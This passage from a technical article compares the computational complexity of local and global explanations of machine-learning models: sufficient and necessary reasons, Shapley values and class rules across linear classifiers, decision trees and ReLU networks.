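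Bassan and colleagues illustrate the duality with an example that contradicts the uniqueness theorem in the same paper. The example's local contrastive reasons are {1,2}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}, and it gives {2,4} as the smallest set that contains a feature from each. But {1,4}, {2,5} and {2,6} are equally small and also work, so there would be four smallest global reasons. The theorem still holds, but no function defined on all combinations of feature values can have exactly these contrastive reasons.

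The duality also holds with sufficient and contrastive reasons swapped, so a set is a global contrastive reason exactly when it shares a feature with every local sufficient reason. But a local sufficient reason may need more than one feature, and a minimal global contrastive reason need not be unique. For example, if a model outputs 1 when exactly one of its two features is 1, flipping either feature changes the output at every input, so {1} and {2} are both minimal global contrastive reasons.

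### What if the list contains every feature?

The explanation that is much easier to find is just the list of features that matter for at least one input. In 2026, when they proposed a more flexible definition, Bassan and colleagues themselves raised the objection that the unique minimal set consists of all features that are not strictly redundant, and that these "may, in practice, be all of them".

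A global sufficient reason must include every feature that affects the output on even one input. In the earlier rule with 1,000 features, "$x_1$, or all the other 999", the output equals $x_1$ on all but one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs. The smallest global sufficient reason still contains all 1,000 features, because changing any of the other 999 changes the output when $x_1$ is 0 and the rest are 1. But {1} is a sufficient reason for every input with $x_1 = 1$. Half of all inputs therefore have a local explanation with one feature, and that explanation is more informative than the global list.

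Realistic models can come close to this. Simas took a decision tree that classifies images of digits, with each image divided into sixteen blocks that have four possible values each. Comparing the tree's leaves covered all 4¹⁶ combinations, about 4.3 billion, and showed that fifteen of the sixteen blocks matter. On only a few hundred held-out images, eleven would have been enough. In a trained network, every feature probably matters, because training usually leaves some weight on each one and its effects would cancel on every possible input only by coincidence. A user could guess this without running any checks.

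The complexity result compares how much computation it takes to find two answers that satisfy the same formula, and for many models the answer that is easier to compute carries little information. So the result does not show that people can understand a whole network more easily than one of its outputs. One remedy is to score each feature in the list. Capdevielle and Cifuentes count the inputs at which each feature is necessary, which takes time quadratic in the size of a decision tree with yes/no features. They tried the score on trees trained on three public datasets. On census data about incomes, it ranked capital gains, years of education and family relationship highest when the trees used five or six value ranges per numerical feature, and it ranked race near the bottom, which fits what other analysts of the data had found.

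Engineers can also use the list to find features they can remove. Simas describes a vehicle controller that uses eight yes/no sensors to choose between braking, steering and continuing. Two hazard sensors determine every decision, so an engineer can remove the other six without changing what the controller does in any situation.

For protected features such as gender or age, the goal is to show that the model doesn't use them. Bassan and colleagues adopt Darwiche and Hirth's definition, under which a model is biased if changing only the protected features would alter at least one of its decisions. A model is therefore unbiased exactly when all protected features are globally redundant. Testing a sample of inputs cannot establish this. In the model with 1,000 features, flipping $x_2$ changes the output at only two of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs, which random tests would almost never find. A coNP check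 would detect this change if it finished. When a check finds bias, it produces evidence that anyone can verify, such as two applicants who differ only in gender and get different decisions.

When checking all inputs, the auditor can also test the protected features one at a time. If flipping several features together changes a decision, then flipping just one of them changes the decision for some applicant, possibly a different one. So if no protected feature matters alone for any applicant, no combination of them does either. Testing one feature at a time can fail for a single decision. If debts and income were both protected, flipping either one would leave the approval of (0,1,0) in place, and the auditor would miss that flipping both leads to a rejection.

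Such a certificate covers only direct use of gender. A lender's model can ignore gender completely and still treat women worse through features that correlate with it, such as occupation or part-time work. The check can also be too strict, since a model fails it even if gender changes the decision only for applicants who could never exist.

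## When is the whole model harder to explain, and when is there no difference?

For linear classifiers, the whole model is harder to explain than one output. A short greedy calculation finds the smallest sufficient reason for one output, but finding the smallest one for all outputs is coNP-complete, and so is checking whether a given set is a global sufficient reason. Bassan and colleagues, who proved both results in their 2024 comparison, see them as support for Christoph Molnar's informal claim that the weights of a linear classifier help to interpret its individual decisions but may not do the same for its overall behavior.

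### Linear classifiers and sums of weights

Suppose a classifier has four yes/no features with weights 3, 5, 8 and 1, and outputs 1 when the weights of the "yes" features add up to at least 9. The last feature can change the output only if the other three add up to exactly 8. They can, because 3 + 5 = 8, so the last feature matters. If the threshold is 8 instead, the other three would have to add up to exactly 7, but their possible totals are 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 13 and 16. The last feature then never changes the output, and the first three form a global sufficient reason.

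The last weight is 1 in both classifiers, so its size doesn't reveal whether the feature matters. That depends on whether some of the other weights add up to a particular number, which is the subset sum problem again. Any list of positive whole numbers and any target T give such a classifier: use the numbers as weights, add a feature with weight 1, and set the threshold at T + 1. The added feature is globally redundant exactly when no selection from the list adds up to T. (Bassan and colleagues give the added feature a weight of ½, which has the same effect.)

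Checking whether S is sufficient for one input takes a few additions, because the features in S have known values and so a known total. With the threshold at 9, the first three features add up to 3 at the input (1,0,0,1). The last feature can raise this to 4 at most, so {1,2,3} is sufficient there. At (1,1,0,1) they add up to 8, and the last feature can raise this to 9, so {1,2,3} is not sufficient. A global check has to confirm, for every combination of values of the features in S, that the remaining features can't change the output, and the number of combinations doubles with each feature in S.

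The same construction makes it hard to find the smallest global reason. If some selection adds up to T, then every feature in the classifier matters, including those outside the selection:

- For a number z in the selection, turn on the rest of the selection and the added feature. The total is T + 1 − z, and turning on z's feature brings it to exactly T + 1.
- For a number z outside the selection, turn on the selection alone. The total is T, and z carries it over the threshold.

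The smallest global reason therefore contains all the features if T is reachable and leaves out at least one if it isn't. An algorithm that could always tell these cases apart would solve the subset sum problem.

Ranking the features by weight, which made the local problem easy, still helps a little, because a heavier feature matters whenever a lighter one does. Suppose turning on the lighter feature carries some total over the threshold. If the heavier feature is off, turning it on instead also works. If it is on, turning it off and the lighter one on leaves the total below the threshold, and turning the heavier one back on then carries the total over. The smallest global reason therefore consists of the heaviest features (ignoring minus signs), and the only hard part is finding how many to include. Binary search can find this number for 1,000 features with about ten checks, but each check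 is a subset sum question.

### When linear classifiers are easy after all

Subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits. An algorithm can go through the weights one at a time and keep a list of the totals it can reach so far. For 3, 5 and 8, the list starts with just 0, then becomes 0 and 3, then 0, 3, 5 and 8, and finally the seven totals above. This method, called dynamic programming, stores at most one more total than the sum of the weights. With 1,000 features and whole-number weights up to 100, the list has at most 100,001 entries, and building it takes about 100 million steps, which a computer can do in seconds.

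The method doesn't contradict the hardness result, because complexity theorists measure time against the length of the model's description. A weight with 100 digits takes 100 characters to write down but allows about 10¹⁰⁰ different totals. An engineer could round the weights to small whole numbers and run the method on the rounded classifier, but the answer might not hold for the original, because rounding can create or remove an exact equality such as 3 + 5 = 8.

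The hardness also disappears if each feature can take any value in a range. Suppose the features of the classifier with threshold 8 can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Setting the first to 1, the second to 0.8 and the third to 0 gives a total of 7, and the last feature can now change the output. If a linear classifier on such inputs can give both outputs, a feature matters exactly when its weight isn't zero. Finding the smallest global reason then only requires checking which weights are nonzero, so it is no longer harder than finding a local one.

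Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that global redundancy is easy to check on continuous inputs for a wider class of models. This contradicts a remark in the appendix of the 2024 comparison, which extends the hardness of global queries on linear classifiers to continuous inputs. The calculation above supports the 2025 result.

An additive model computes a separate score for each feature, adds up the scores and compares the sum with a threshold. In a linear classifier, the score is the feature's value times its weight. In other additive models it can be a smooth curve, or the output of a small neural network or a group of decision trees that reads only that feature. Their results for these models include the following:

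| Values each feature can take | Source of the scores | Checking a local sufficient reason | Checking global redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Any | P | coNP-complete |
| Many separate values | Smooth curves | P | coNP-complete |
| Any number in a range | Smooth curves | P | P |
| Many separate values, or any number in a range | Neural networks or groups of trees | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

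The last two columns are comparable because a feature is globally redundant exactly when all the other features form a global sufficient reason. When each feature has only a few values, an algorithm can run every small network on each value and store the scores. The networks then make the local check no harder, but the global check still has to search through sums of scores. When a feature has a huge number of values, even finding the highest score that one network can give is hard, so the local check is no longer easier than the global one.

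### Features that are necessary everywhere

For ReLU networks, it is also harder to check whether a feature is necessary globally than for one output. For one output, we flip the feature and run the network once more. A feature is globally necessary only if flipping it changes the output at every input. A single input where the flip has no effect disproves this, so the question is in coNP.

Bassan and colleagues proved that checking whether an input feature is globally necessary is coNP-complete. Their proof uses a network that computes "the formula, and y", with "and" in place of the "or" in the earlier proof for redundancy. Flipping y changes this network's output if and only if the formula is true, so y is globally necessary exactly when the formula is always true.

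Global necessity is in P for linear classifiers and trees. In a linear classifier, turning a feature on always moves the total in the same direction, so a feature whose flip changes every output must determine the output alone. Suppose the fourth feature in the example had a weight of 20 and the threshold were 20. The other three features add up to at most 16, so the output would be 1 exactly when the fourth feature is on. Checking this takes two sums, the highest total without the feature and the lowest total with it. In a tree, a feature is globally necessary if every path tests it and no two paths to leaves with the same output conflict only on that feature.

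Very few models have a globally necessary feature. The lender's model has none, since even debts make no difference to an applicant with a steady income. For a trained network, flipping the feature on a few random inputs will usually turn up one where the output stays the same, which is enough to show that the feature isn't globally necessary. The hardness proof relies on networks where such inputs may be extremely rare.

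Bassan and colleagues state that the local test on networks becomes NP-complete when features are real-valued, so local explanations have a proven advantage on this query only when features take few values.

### Checks that are equally hard

For ReLU networks, checking whether a given set S is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete both locally and globally. We can also translate each check into the other. To turn a local check at x into a global one, Bassan and colleagues build a new network that copies the original on inputs that agree with x on S and outputs 1 on all others. Two inputs with the same values on S can then get different outputs only if they agree with x on S, so S is a global sufficient reason for the new network exactly when it is a local one for the original.

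To translate in the other direction, we can build a network that takes two inputs x and z and outputs 1 if the original gives the same output for x as for the mixed input $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$. The set S is a global sufficient reason for the original exactly when this new network always outputs 1. Checking that is a local question, namely whether the empty set is a sufficient reason for the new network's output at the all-zeros input. A linear classifier can't compare two outputs in this way, so its local and global checks may differ in difficulty.

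Deciding whether a feature is redundant in a linear classifier is also coNP-complete, both for one input and for all inputs, and the two questions can be the same. Suppose all the weights are positive and the input is all ones. Fixing a set of features guarantees the output 1 exactly when their weights alone reach the threshold. A feature belongs to some minimal reason if some set reaches the threshold with it and falls short without it, which is also the condition for the feature to matter globally. The greedy method can find a smallest reason at this input without considering any others, but a redundancy test has to account for every minimal reason.

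### Counting completions

Counting completions is #P-complete for networks and linear classifiers and takes polynomial time for trees, whether the explanation covers one input or all inputs. The global version stays in #P because it is still a count, over pairs of inputs instead of single inputs.

For a tree, an algorithm can compute the global count from pairs of leaves that have the same output and don't conflict on the fixed features. It adds up the shares of input pairs that land on them. In the lender's tree with only the debts fixed, half of all input pairs have no debts and land on the same approving leaf. In another eighth, both inputs have debts and an income, and in another eighth, both have debts and no income. The global count for this set is therefore three quarters.

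For linear classifiers, Bassan and colleagues proved the global count hard by showing how to recover any local count from it. Suppose we want q, the share of completions that keep an output of 1 at some input. Build a new classifier on the features that aren't fixed, and add a feature whose weight is so large that the output is always 1 when it is on. When it is off, the new classifier gives the same outputs as the original. The new classifier therefore outputs 1 on a share p = (1 + q)/2 of its inputs. Its global count with no features fixed is the chance that two random inputs get the same output:

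$$c = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Knowing c alone leaves two candidates for p, one above one half and one below. The added feature guarantees that the larger one is right, and solving for q gives

$$q = \sqrt{2c - 1}.$$

For the applicant (1,1,0) with only the debts fixed, p = ¾ and c = 9/16 + 1/16 = 5/8. This gives q = √¼ = ½, which matches the direct count. An algorithm for global counts would therefore also compute local ones. If the output is 0, the same method works with a large negative weight.

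This hardness applies to exact counts. We can usually estimate the share to within about one percentage point by running any of these models on 10,000 random completions, or on 10,000 random pairs for the global version. But as with tests for bias, sampling can't confirm that the share is exactly 100%, as a sufficient reason requires.

Exact counting is also easy for linear classifiers with small whole-number weights. Barceló and colleagues use dynamic programming to count how many combinations of weights add up to each total. With the weights 3, 5 and 8, two combinations add up to 8, and five of the eight combinations add up to 8 or more. For networks, counting remains #P-complete even with small weights.

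### Shapley values

Counts of completions give a number to a set of features, but many popular tools give one to each feature. Most of these tools use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and is the basis of a method called SHAP. Let $e_x(S)$ be the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from x and something else fills in the rest. The Shapley value of feature i at x is

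$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq [n]\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(e_x(S\cup\{i\}) - e_x(S)\bigr),$$

where [n] is the set of all features. Imagine revealing the features of x one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of i is the average change in $e_x$ at the moment we reveal i.

For the applicant (1,1,0), if all combinations of the missing features are equally likely, the average output is ¾ before we reveal any features. It falls to ½ if we reveal the debts first, rises to 1 if we reveal the income first, and is 1 once we have revealed both. The debts change the average by −¼ if they come first and by 0 if they come after the income, so their Shapley value is −1/8. The Shapley value is 3/8 for income and 0 for the application channel.

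Versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in the missing features. Baseline SHAP takes their values from one fixed reference input. Interventional SHAP draws them from the data distribution without regard to the revealed features, and conditional SHAP draws them from the part of the distribution that matches the revealed features. If the features are independent, interventional and conditional SHAP give the same result.

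Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare these local values with a global one, defined as the average of the local values over the data distribution:

$$\Phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\phi_i(x)].$$

This average can be uninformative. For the lender, the Shapley value of debts is 3/8 at (0,0,0), 1/8 at (0,1,0), −3/8 at (1,0,0) and −1/8 at (1,1,0), and these average to zero. The values for income also average to zero. The average of $e_x(S)$ over all x is the model's average output for every S, so every difference in the formula averages to zero. This happens with interventional SHAP whenever the features are independent and with conditional SHAP for every distribution.

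Global conditional SHAP therefore takes no work to compute, while computing the local version is NP-hard even for decision trees when the distribution comes from a dataset. As with the list of all features that matter, the global answer is easy to get but gives very little information.

Analysts often average the sizes of the local values, ignoring their signs, which gives ¼ for both debts and income in the lender's model. Marzouk and colleagues do not analyze other ways of combining local values.

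The average is informative for baseline SHAP, and for interventional SHAP when features depend on one another. For example, if the reference is an applicant with no debts and no income, the global baseline values for the lender are −3/8 for debts and 1/8 for income.

Marzouk and colleagues prove that both versions take polynomial time, locally and globally, for decision trees, linear regression, and groups of trees whose outputs are added up. This holds even when the data come from a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state influences each feature's value and so makes the features depend on one another. Datasets and independent features are special cases of such models.

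Even baseline SHAP is hard to compute for neural networks, as the classifier with weights 3, 5, 8 and 1 shows. Suppose we explain the input with all ones, using all zeros as the reference, so that $e_x(S)$ is 1 exactly when the weights in S reach the threshold. At threshold 8, the last feature never changes the output, so its Shapley value is 0. At threshold 9, it changes the output when it joins {1,2} or {3}, because the weights in each of those sets sum to 8, and its Shapley value is 1/6. Deciding whether a Shapley value is positive is therefore at least as hard as subset sum. Marzouk and colleagues build networks that compute such weighted votes, including recurrent ReLU networks, which read their input one item at a time.

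They extend this hardness to the global version. If the data distribution is a dataset with a single row x, the average over the dataset is the local value at x, so global baseline SHAP is at least as hard as local baseline SHAP. Computing the average over a dataset with m rows takes only m local calculations, so for datasets neither version can be much harder than the other, whatever the type of model. The single-row argument fails for interventional SHAP, because the missing features would come from the same row and every value would be zero.

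Shapley values are hard to compute for additive models because of the final comparison with a threshold. Without it, if the features are independent, a feature's Shapley value is its own score minus its average score. In the earlier points system, where a steady income was worth 4 points, an applicant with a steady income would get +2 for it if half of all applicants had one. With the threshold, Bassan and colleagues show in their work on additive models, computing local Shapley values is #P-complete, although dynamic programming again helps when the weights are small and each feature has few values. Similarly, Shapley values for groups of trees are easy to compute if the model adds up the trees' outputs, but hard if the trees vote on a class.

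### All five queries

The table gives the complexity of each query for yes/no features. "One" stands for the local version and "all" for the global one.

| Query | ReLU network, one | ReLU network, all | Decision tree, one | Decision tree, all | Linear classifier, one | Linear classifier, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is S a sufficient reason? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | P | P | P | coNP-complete |
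| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete | NP-complete | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is feature i redundant? | Π₂ᵖ-complete (hardness proof disputed) | coNP-complete | P | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is feature i necessary? | P | coNP-complete | P | P | P | P |
| How many completions keep the output? | #P-complete | #P-complete | P | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

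Explaining the whole model is harder than explaining one output when the local check is fast only because the input is known. The global query extends that check to every input, which can turn a problem in P into a coNP-complete one. This happens for necessity in neural networks and sufficiency in linear classifiers. Decision trees avoid it because their leaves divide all inputs into a short list of cases.

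Explaining the whole model is easier than explaining one output when explaining one output requires searching through many possible sets of features, as in finding the smallest reason for a network or a tree, because only one minimal set exists over all inputs. The two are equally hard when explaining one output already requires covering every combination of values for the remaining features, as in checking whether a given set of features determines a network's output. Covering every input as well only makes the same kind of search longer.

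The type of model can still matter more than the form of the query. On linear classifiers, the smallest-reason query also involves a search through sets of features, but for one input, ranking the features by weight makes that search unnecessary. The global version therefore gains nothing from having only one minimal set, and it is harder because it can encode the subset sum problem.

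## Does the verdict depend on what counts as a global explanation?

For the lender's model, the smallest global sufficient reason is {1,2}. An applicant learns from it that debts and income determine the decision, but not whether debts help or hurt. A different kind of global explanation gives a rule for one output, such as "every applicant with a steady income gets approved". This is also a claim about all inputs, and it is more useful to the applicant. If global explanations are rules like this, linear classifiers become easy to explain globally, and for neural networks the smallest global explanation is no longer easier to find than the smallest local one.

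### Rules for one output

A class rule is a list E of feature values that guarantees an output c:

$$\text{for every } x:\quad \text{if } x \text{ matches } E, \text{ then } f(x) = c.$$

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, introduced the name "absolute explanation" for a class rule that no longer guarantees the class if we drop any value from it. It is absolute because it doesn't depend on a particular input. Their example is a model that predicts whether a customer will wait for a restaurant table. One absolute explanation for waiting is that the restaurant has some customers and the estimated wait is at most an hour. Another is that it is the weekend, the restaurant isn't in the top price category and the estimated wait is at most an hour. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) calls the same notion a "global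 AXp" (for "abductive explanation"), and logicians call it a prime implicant.

The lender's model has two minimal rules for approval, "no debts" and "steady income", and one for rejection, "debts and no steady income". Every approval rule contradicts every rejection rule on at least one feature, because otherwise some applicant would match both and be both approved and rejected. Ignatiev and colleagues use this to compute all the minimal rules for one output from all the minimal rules for the other. Here, contradicting both "no debts" and "steady income" gives the rejection rule.

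If we take a sufficient reason for one output and write down the values of its features, we get a class rule. At (1,1,0), for example, the reason {2} becomes "steady income guarantees approval". Conversely, the features in a class rule form a sufficient reason for every input that matches it. We can therefore check a class rule by picking any matching input and running the local check, which is coNP-complete for ReLU networks and in P for decision trees and linear classifiers.

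For linear classifiers, this reverses the earlier verdict. Checking a global feature set is coNP-complete because the check has to cover every combination of values the features in the set can take, but a rule fixes a single combination. In the classifier with weights 3, 5, 8 and 1 and threshold 9, turning on the third and fourth features guarantees the output 1, which we can confirm by adding 8 and 1. Checking the rule doesn't require finding out whether the fourth feature ever matters, which is the question that led to the subset sum problem.

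### Finding the shortest rule

For a neural network, finding the shortest rule for an output is as hard as finding the smallest sufficient reason for one input. Christopher Umans proved that deciding whether a formula has an implicant (a class rule for the output "true") with at most k conditions is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. According to *Explainability via Short Formulas* (2022), this solved a long-open problem posed by Larry Stockmeyer. Since a ReLU network can compute any formula, the problem is at least as hard for networks. It is also no harder, because deciding whether there is a short rule such that every matching input gets the output c is a problem in Σ₂ᵖ.

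The local problem also requires the rule to match the given input. It is a case of the shortest implicant core problem in Dick and Umans (2009), *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems*, which is to find the shortest part of a given implicant that is still an implicant. A complete input fixes every feature, so it is an implicant for its own output, and its shortest core is the smallest local reason. Barceló and colleagues started their hardness proof from the shortest implicant core problem.

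Requiring the rule to match the input cuts the number of candidates from 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ, because each feature is either in the rule with its given value or left out. But it excludes short rules that don't match. Take the model "$x_1$, or all the other 999 features" at the input where $x_1 = 0$ and all the others are 1. The smallest local reason has 999 features, while the shortest class rule for the same output is "$x_1 = 1$". Neither problem is simply a version of the other, and *Explainability via Short Formulas* includes a separate hardness proof for explanations tied to a given input, because Umans's theorem didn't directly cover them.

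Accepting a longer core doesn't help in the worst case. Dick and Umans report that it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even to find a core within a factor of $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the shortest, where n is the size of the problem and ε is any small positive number. For large problems, this factor can be a hundred or a thousand.

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) compares local reasons and class rules for decision trees. An algorithm can find a subset-minimal one of either kind in polynomial time. Finding the smallest local reason is NP-hard, and finding the shortest class rule isn't in P unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] coincide. Specialists believe that these classes, which come from the finer theory of complexity that Barceló and colleagues used, are different. The path to a leaf always gives a rule, but there may be a shorter one that covers several leaves.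 In the lender's tree, the path to one approving leaf tests debts and income, but income alone guarantees approval.

The shortest rule is easy to find only for linear classifiers. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2026), in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, use nearly the same greedy method as for one input, but the algorithm also chooses each feature's value. In the earlier points system (income 4, savings 3, guarantor 1, debts −2, threshold 3), it again picks income and savings, so "steady income and savings" is a shortest rule for approval.

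| Query | ReLU network | Decision tree | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reason for one input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | P |
| Shortest class rule | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Not in P unless FPT = W[1] | P |
| Smallest global set of features | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |

Class rules are about as hard to find as local reasons because they lack the property that made global feature sets easier to find. The features shared by two global sufficient reasons also form a global sufficient reason, so there is only one minimal set. But two class rules, such as "no debts" and "steady income" for loan approval, may share no conditions. Their overlap is then the empty rule, which would approve everyone.

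### Rules that compare features

Calautti and colleagues also allow conditions that compare two features. In their example, a bank's model uses four yes/no features: stable employment ($v_1$), high income ($v_2$), existing debt ($v_3$) and good credit history ($v_4$). A rule for approval might be

$$v_1 = 1 \ \text{ and } \ v_3 = v_4.$$

It guarantees a loan to applicants with stable employment if they have no debt and a poor credit history, or debt and a good credit history. A single list of feature values can't express this condition.

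Suppose the bank approves everyone with stable employment except those who have both debt and a poor credit history, which is 6 of the 16 possible applicants. The rule above covers 4 of them, as do "stable employment and no debt" and "stable employment and a good credit history". None of the three can be widened without covering someone the bank rejects. Joining two of them with "and" gives a rule that covers only 2 applicants. Joining them with "or" would cover all 6, but Calautti and colleagues leave "or" out of their language because a rule could then list every approved applicant, and such a list can be exponentially long.

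For linear classifiers, checking such a rule takes only logarithmic space, meaning memory for little more than a few counters and positions in the model's description. Every problem solvable in logarithmic space is also in P. For networks, the check is coNP-complete, even for the empty rule.

Checking whether a rule guarantees an output is also coNP-complete for decision diagrams. Calautti and colleagues call this somewhat surprising, since people usually consider diagrams easier to interpret than networks. The difficulty comes from rules that compare features. If a rule only fixes values, we can delete the branches that contradict it and see whether a leaf with the wrong output is still reachable. With comparisons, we can encode formulas that a small diagram couldn't compute on its own. We give each occurrence of a variable its own name, so that "x and not x" becomes "a and not b", and build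 a small diagram for the new formula. The rule "a = b" then guarantees the output 0 exactly when the original formula is never true, and deciding whether a formula is never true is coNP-complete.

Comparisons also make it harder to tell whether a rule is as wide as possible, meaning that no other rule for the same output covers the same inputs and more. If rules only fix values, it is enough to try dropping each value in turn. With comparisons, the rule "a = 0, b = 0 and s = 0" can also be widened to "a = s and b = 0", "a = 0 and b = s", or "a = s and b = s", and the number of such options doubles with each additional feature. Calautti and colleagues prove that checking whether a rule is as wide as possible is Π₂ᵖ-complete for networks and diagrams. In their proof for networks, each way of widening the rule corresponds to a choice of values for some of a formula's variables, and the wider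 rule works only if that choice makes the formula true for all values of the remaining variables.

### Necessary conditions

A class rule gives conditions that are enough for an output. We can also ask which conditions every input with that output meets. At the bank, every approved applicant has stable employment, so stable employment is a necessary condition for approval. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025) points out that such conditions can expose bias, for example if only men can get a loan.

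Necessary conditions combine in a way that class rules don't. If every approved applicant meets condition A and every one meets condition B, then every one meets "A and B". So the tightest necessary condition is unique, though there may be several ways to write it. If two tightest conditions covered different sets of inputs, joining them with "and" would give a tighter one. For the same reason, it makes no difference whether "tightest" means covering the fewest inputs or having no necessary condition strictly inside it.

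This lets us find the tightest condition by testing each individual comparison, such as "$v_1 = 1$" or "$v_3 = v_4$", and joining the necessary ones with "and". With 1,000 features there are about a million comparisons. For linear classifiers and trees, each test takes logarithmic space. To test whether a steady income is necessary in the points system, we compute the highest total without it. Savings and a guarantor give 4 points, which is enough for approval, so a steady income isn't necessary. It would be necessary if approval required 5 points.

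For decision diagrams, necessary conditions are much easier to check than class rules. An approved input that violates any one of a necessary condition's comparisons is a counterexample, so the algorithm can check each comparison separately. A counterexample to a class rule must satisfy all of the rule's comparisons at once.

For networks, checking a necessary condition is coNP-complete, and checking that it is the tightest one is DP-complete. A DP problem combines an NP question with a coNP question, and its answer is "yes" only if both answers are "yes". Here the coNP question is whether every approved input meets the condition. The NP question is whether each comparison that the condition doesn't imply fails for some approved input. A list with one such input per comparison proves that the answer to the NP question is "yes".

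| Question about a condition | Linear classifier | Decision diagram | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it necessary for the output? | Logarithmic space | P | coNP-complete |
| Is it the tightest necessary condition? | Logarithmic space | P | DP-complete |
| Does it guarantee the output? | Logarithmic space | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is it as wide as possible? | In coNP | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
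| Does it cover the most inputs of any rule? | Logarithmic space | In Π₂ᵖ | In Π₂ᵖ, NP-hard and coNP-hard |

The entries that begin with "In" give only upper limits on difficulty, and the exact difficulty is unknown. For example, nobody has shown whether it is hard to check that a rule for a linear classifier is as wide as possible.

Again, the explanation is easy to compute but can be uninformative. For the lender's approvals, the tightest necessary condition is the empty one, which every applicant satisfies. Some approved applicants have debts, some have no income, and neither "debts = income" nor "debts ≠ income" holds for all of them. The accurate description, "no debts or a steady income", uses an "or", which the language does not allow.

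### Which notion is the global one?

Calautti and colleagues use the same terms as Bassan and colleagues, "global sufficient reason" and "global necessary reason", but describe the underlying notions as fundamentally different. For Calautti and colleagues, a reason is a condition that describes the inputs that get a particular output. For Bassan and colleagues, it is a set of features that isn't tied to any particular output. The two groups also mean different things by "necessary". Bassan and colleagues call a feature globally necessary if flipping it changes the output at every input, while Calautti and colleagues call a condition necessary if every input that gets the output meets it.

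Neither notion covers everything people might want from a global explanation. A feature set leaves out how the features affect the output, and a class rule may apply to few inputs. For example, the lender's rule "no debts" leaves out half of all applicants.

A complete list of rules for an output would have neither gap, and it comes closest to the survey's idea of following a model's whole logic. But finding the shortest list is hard even when we start from a complete one. Dick and Umans treat this as finding the smallest equivalent "or of ands" formula, which is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and prove that even getting within a factor of $n^{1/3-\varepsilon}$ of the smallest size is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. The list can also be far too long to write down. For the majority vote of 101 features, it needs a separate rule for each of the 2 × 10²⁹ minimal reasons, although a linear classifier with 101 equal weights computes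 the same function.

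## What changes when behavior is averaged over a data distribution?

Every explanation so far has had to hold without exception, so a single exception can make it uselessly large. The model "$x_1$, or all the other 999 features" almost always outputs $x_1$, yet its smallest global sufficient reason contains all 1,000 features. If a reason only has to hold with high probability δ, $x_1$ alone is enough. For one output, these relaxed reasons are smaller than strict ones but even harder to find. They are easier to find when averaged over all inputs, because knowing a feature that misleads us about one output still helps on average.

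### Reasons that hold most of the time

*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for relaxing the definition. First, altering a small patch of an image can often change a classifier's output, so a set of pixels that guarantees the output when fixed has to cover much of the image, whatever object it shows. Second, many practical tools already work with probabilities. They fix some features, fill in the rest at random and record how often the output stays the same.

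This frequency is the sufficiency score of the set S at the input x:

$$v_x(S) = \Pr_z\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr).$$

Here z is a random input from some distribution, and the condition restricts it to inputs that agree with x on S. The set S is a δ-sufficient reason if its score is at least δ. When all inputs are equally likely, the score is the fraction of inputs agreeing with x on S that give the same output as x.

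The lender's model approves three quarters of all applicants, so the empty set scores 0.75 at (1,1,0), the applicant with debts and a steady income. Fixing the income raises the score to 1, but fixing only the debts lowers it to 0.5. A strict sufficient reason always remains sufficient when a feature is added, but a δ-sufficient reason may not. For δ = 0.75, the empty set is δ-sufficient, but adding the debts feature gives {1}, which is not.

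Wäldchen and colleagues study Boolean circuits (built from "and", "or" and "not" gates), which ReLU networks can imitate. For every δ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether a δ-sufficient reason with at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. Problems in NP^PP have the form "is there an A such that most B ...?". The class contains Σ₂ᵖ, so the relaxed problem is at least as hard as the strict one, and probably harder.

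In a typical hard problem, we choose truth values for variables. Here we can only choose which features to fix at their values in the input, so a hardness proof has to connect the two kinds of choice. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, sketches how to do this by replacing each variable of a formula with the "and" of, say, 20 new features and explaining the input with all ones. Fixing all 20 makes the variable true, while leaving all 20 free makes it false in all but about one in a million completions. Choosing which features to fix is then almost the same as choosing truth values.

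The construction also adds many extra features and makes the model output 1 if the formula is true or if all the extra features are 1. If the formula can be satisfied, a small set of features scores close to 1. If it can't, a set can score well only by fixing nearly all the extra features. Telling whether the smallest high-scoring set is small or huge is therefore as hard as deciding whether a formula can be satisfied. Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can get within a factor of $n^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest size, for any α between 0 and 1. Returning all n features is already within a factor of n, so in the worst case no fast algorithm does much better.

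Part of the difficulty comes from scores that lie extremely close to δ. If we only need to tell sets that score at least δ from sets that score at most δ − γ, for some fixed gap γ, we can check a candidate by running the model on random completions, and the problem drops to a lower class, NP^BPP. But we still have to search through the candidates, and the approximation result also holds with the gap.

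### Decision trees lose their advantage

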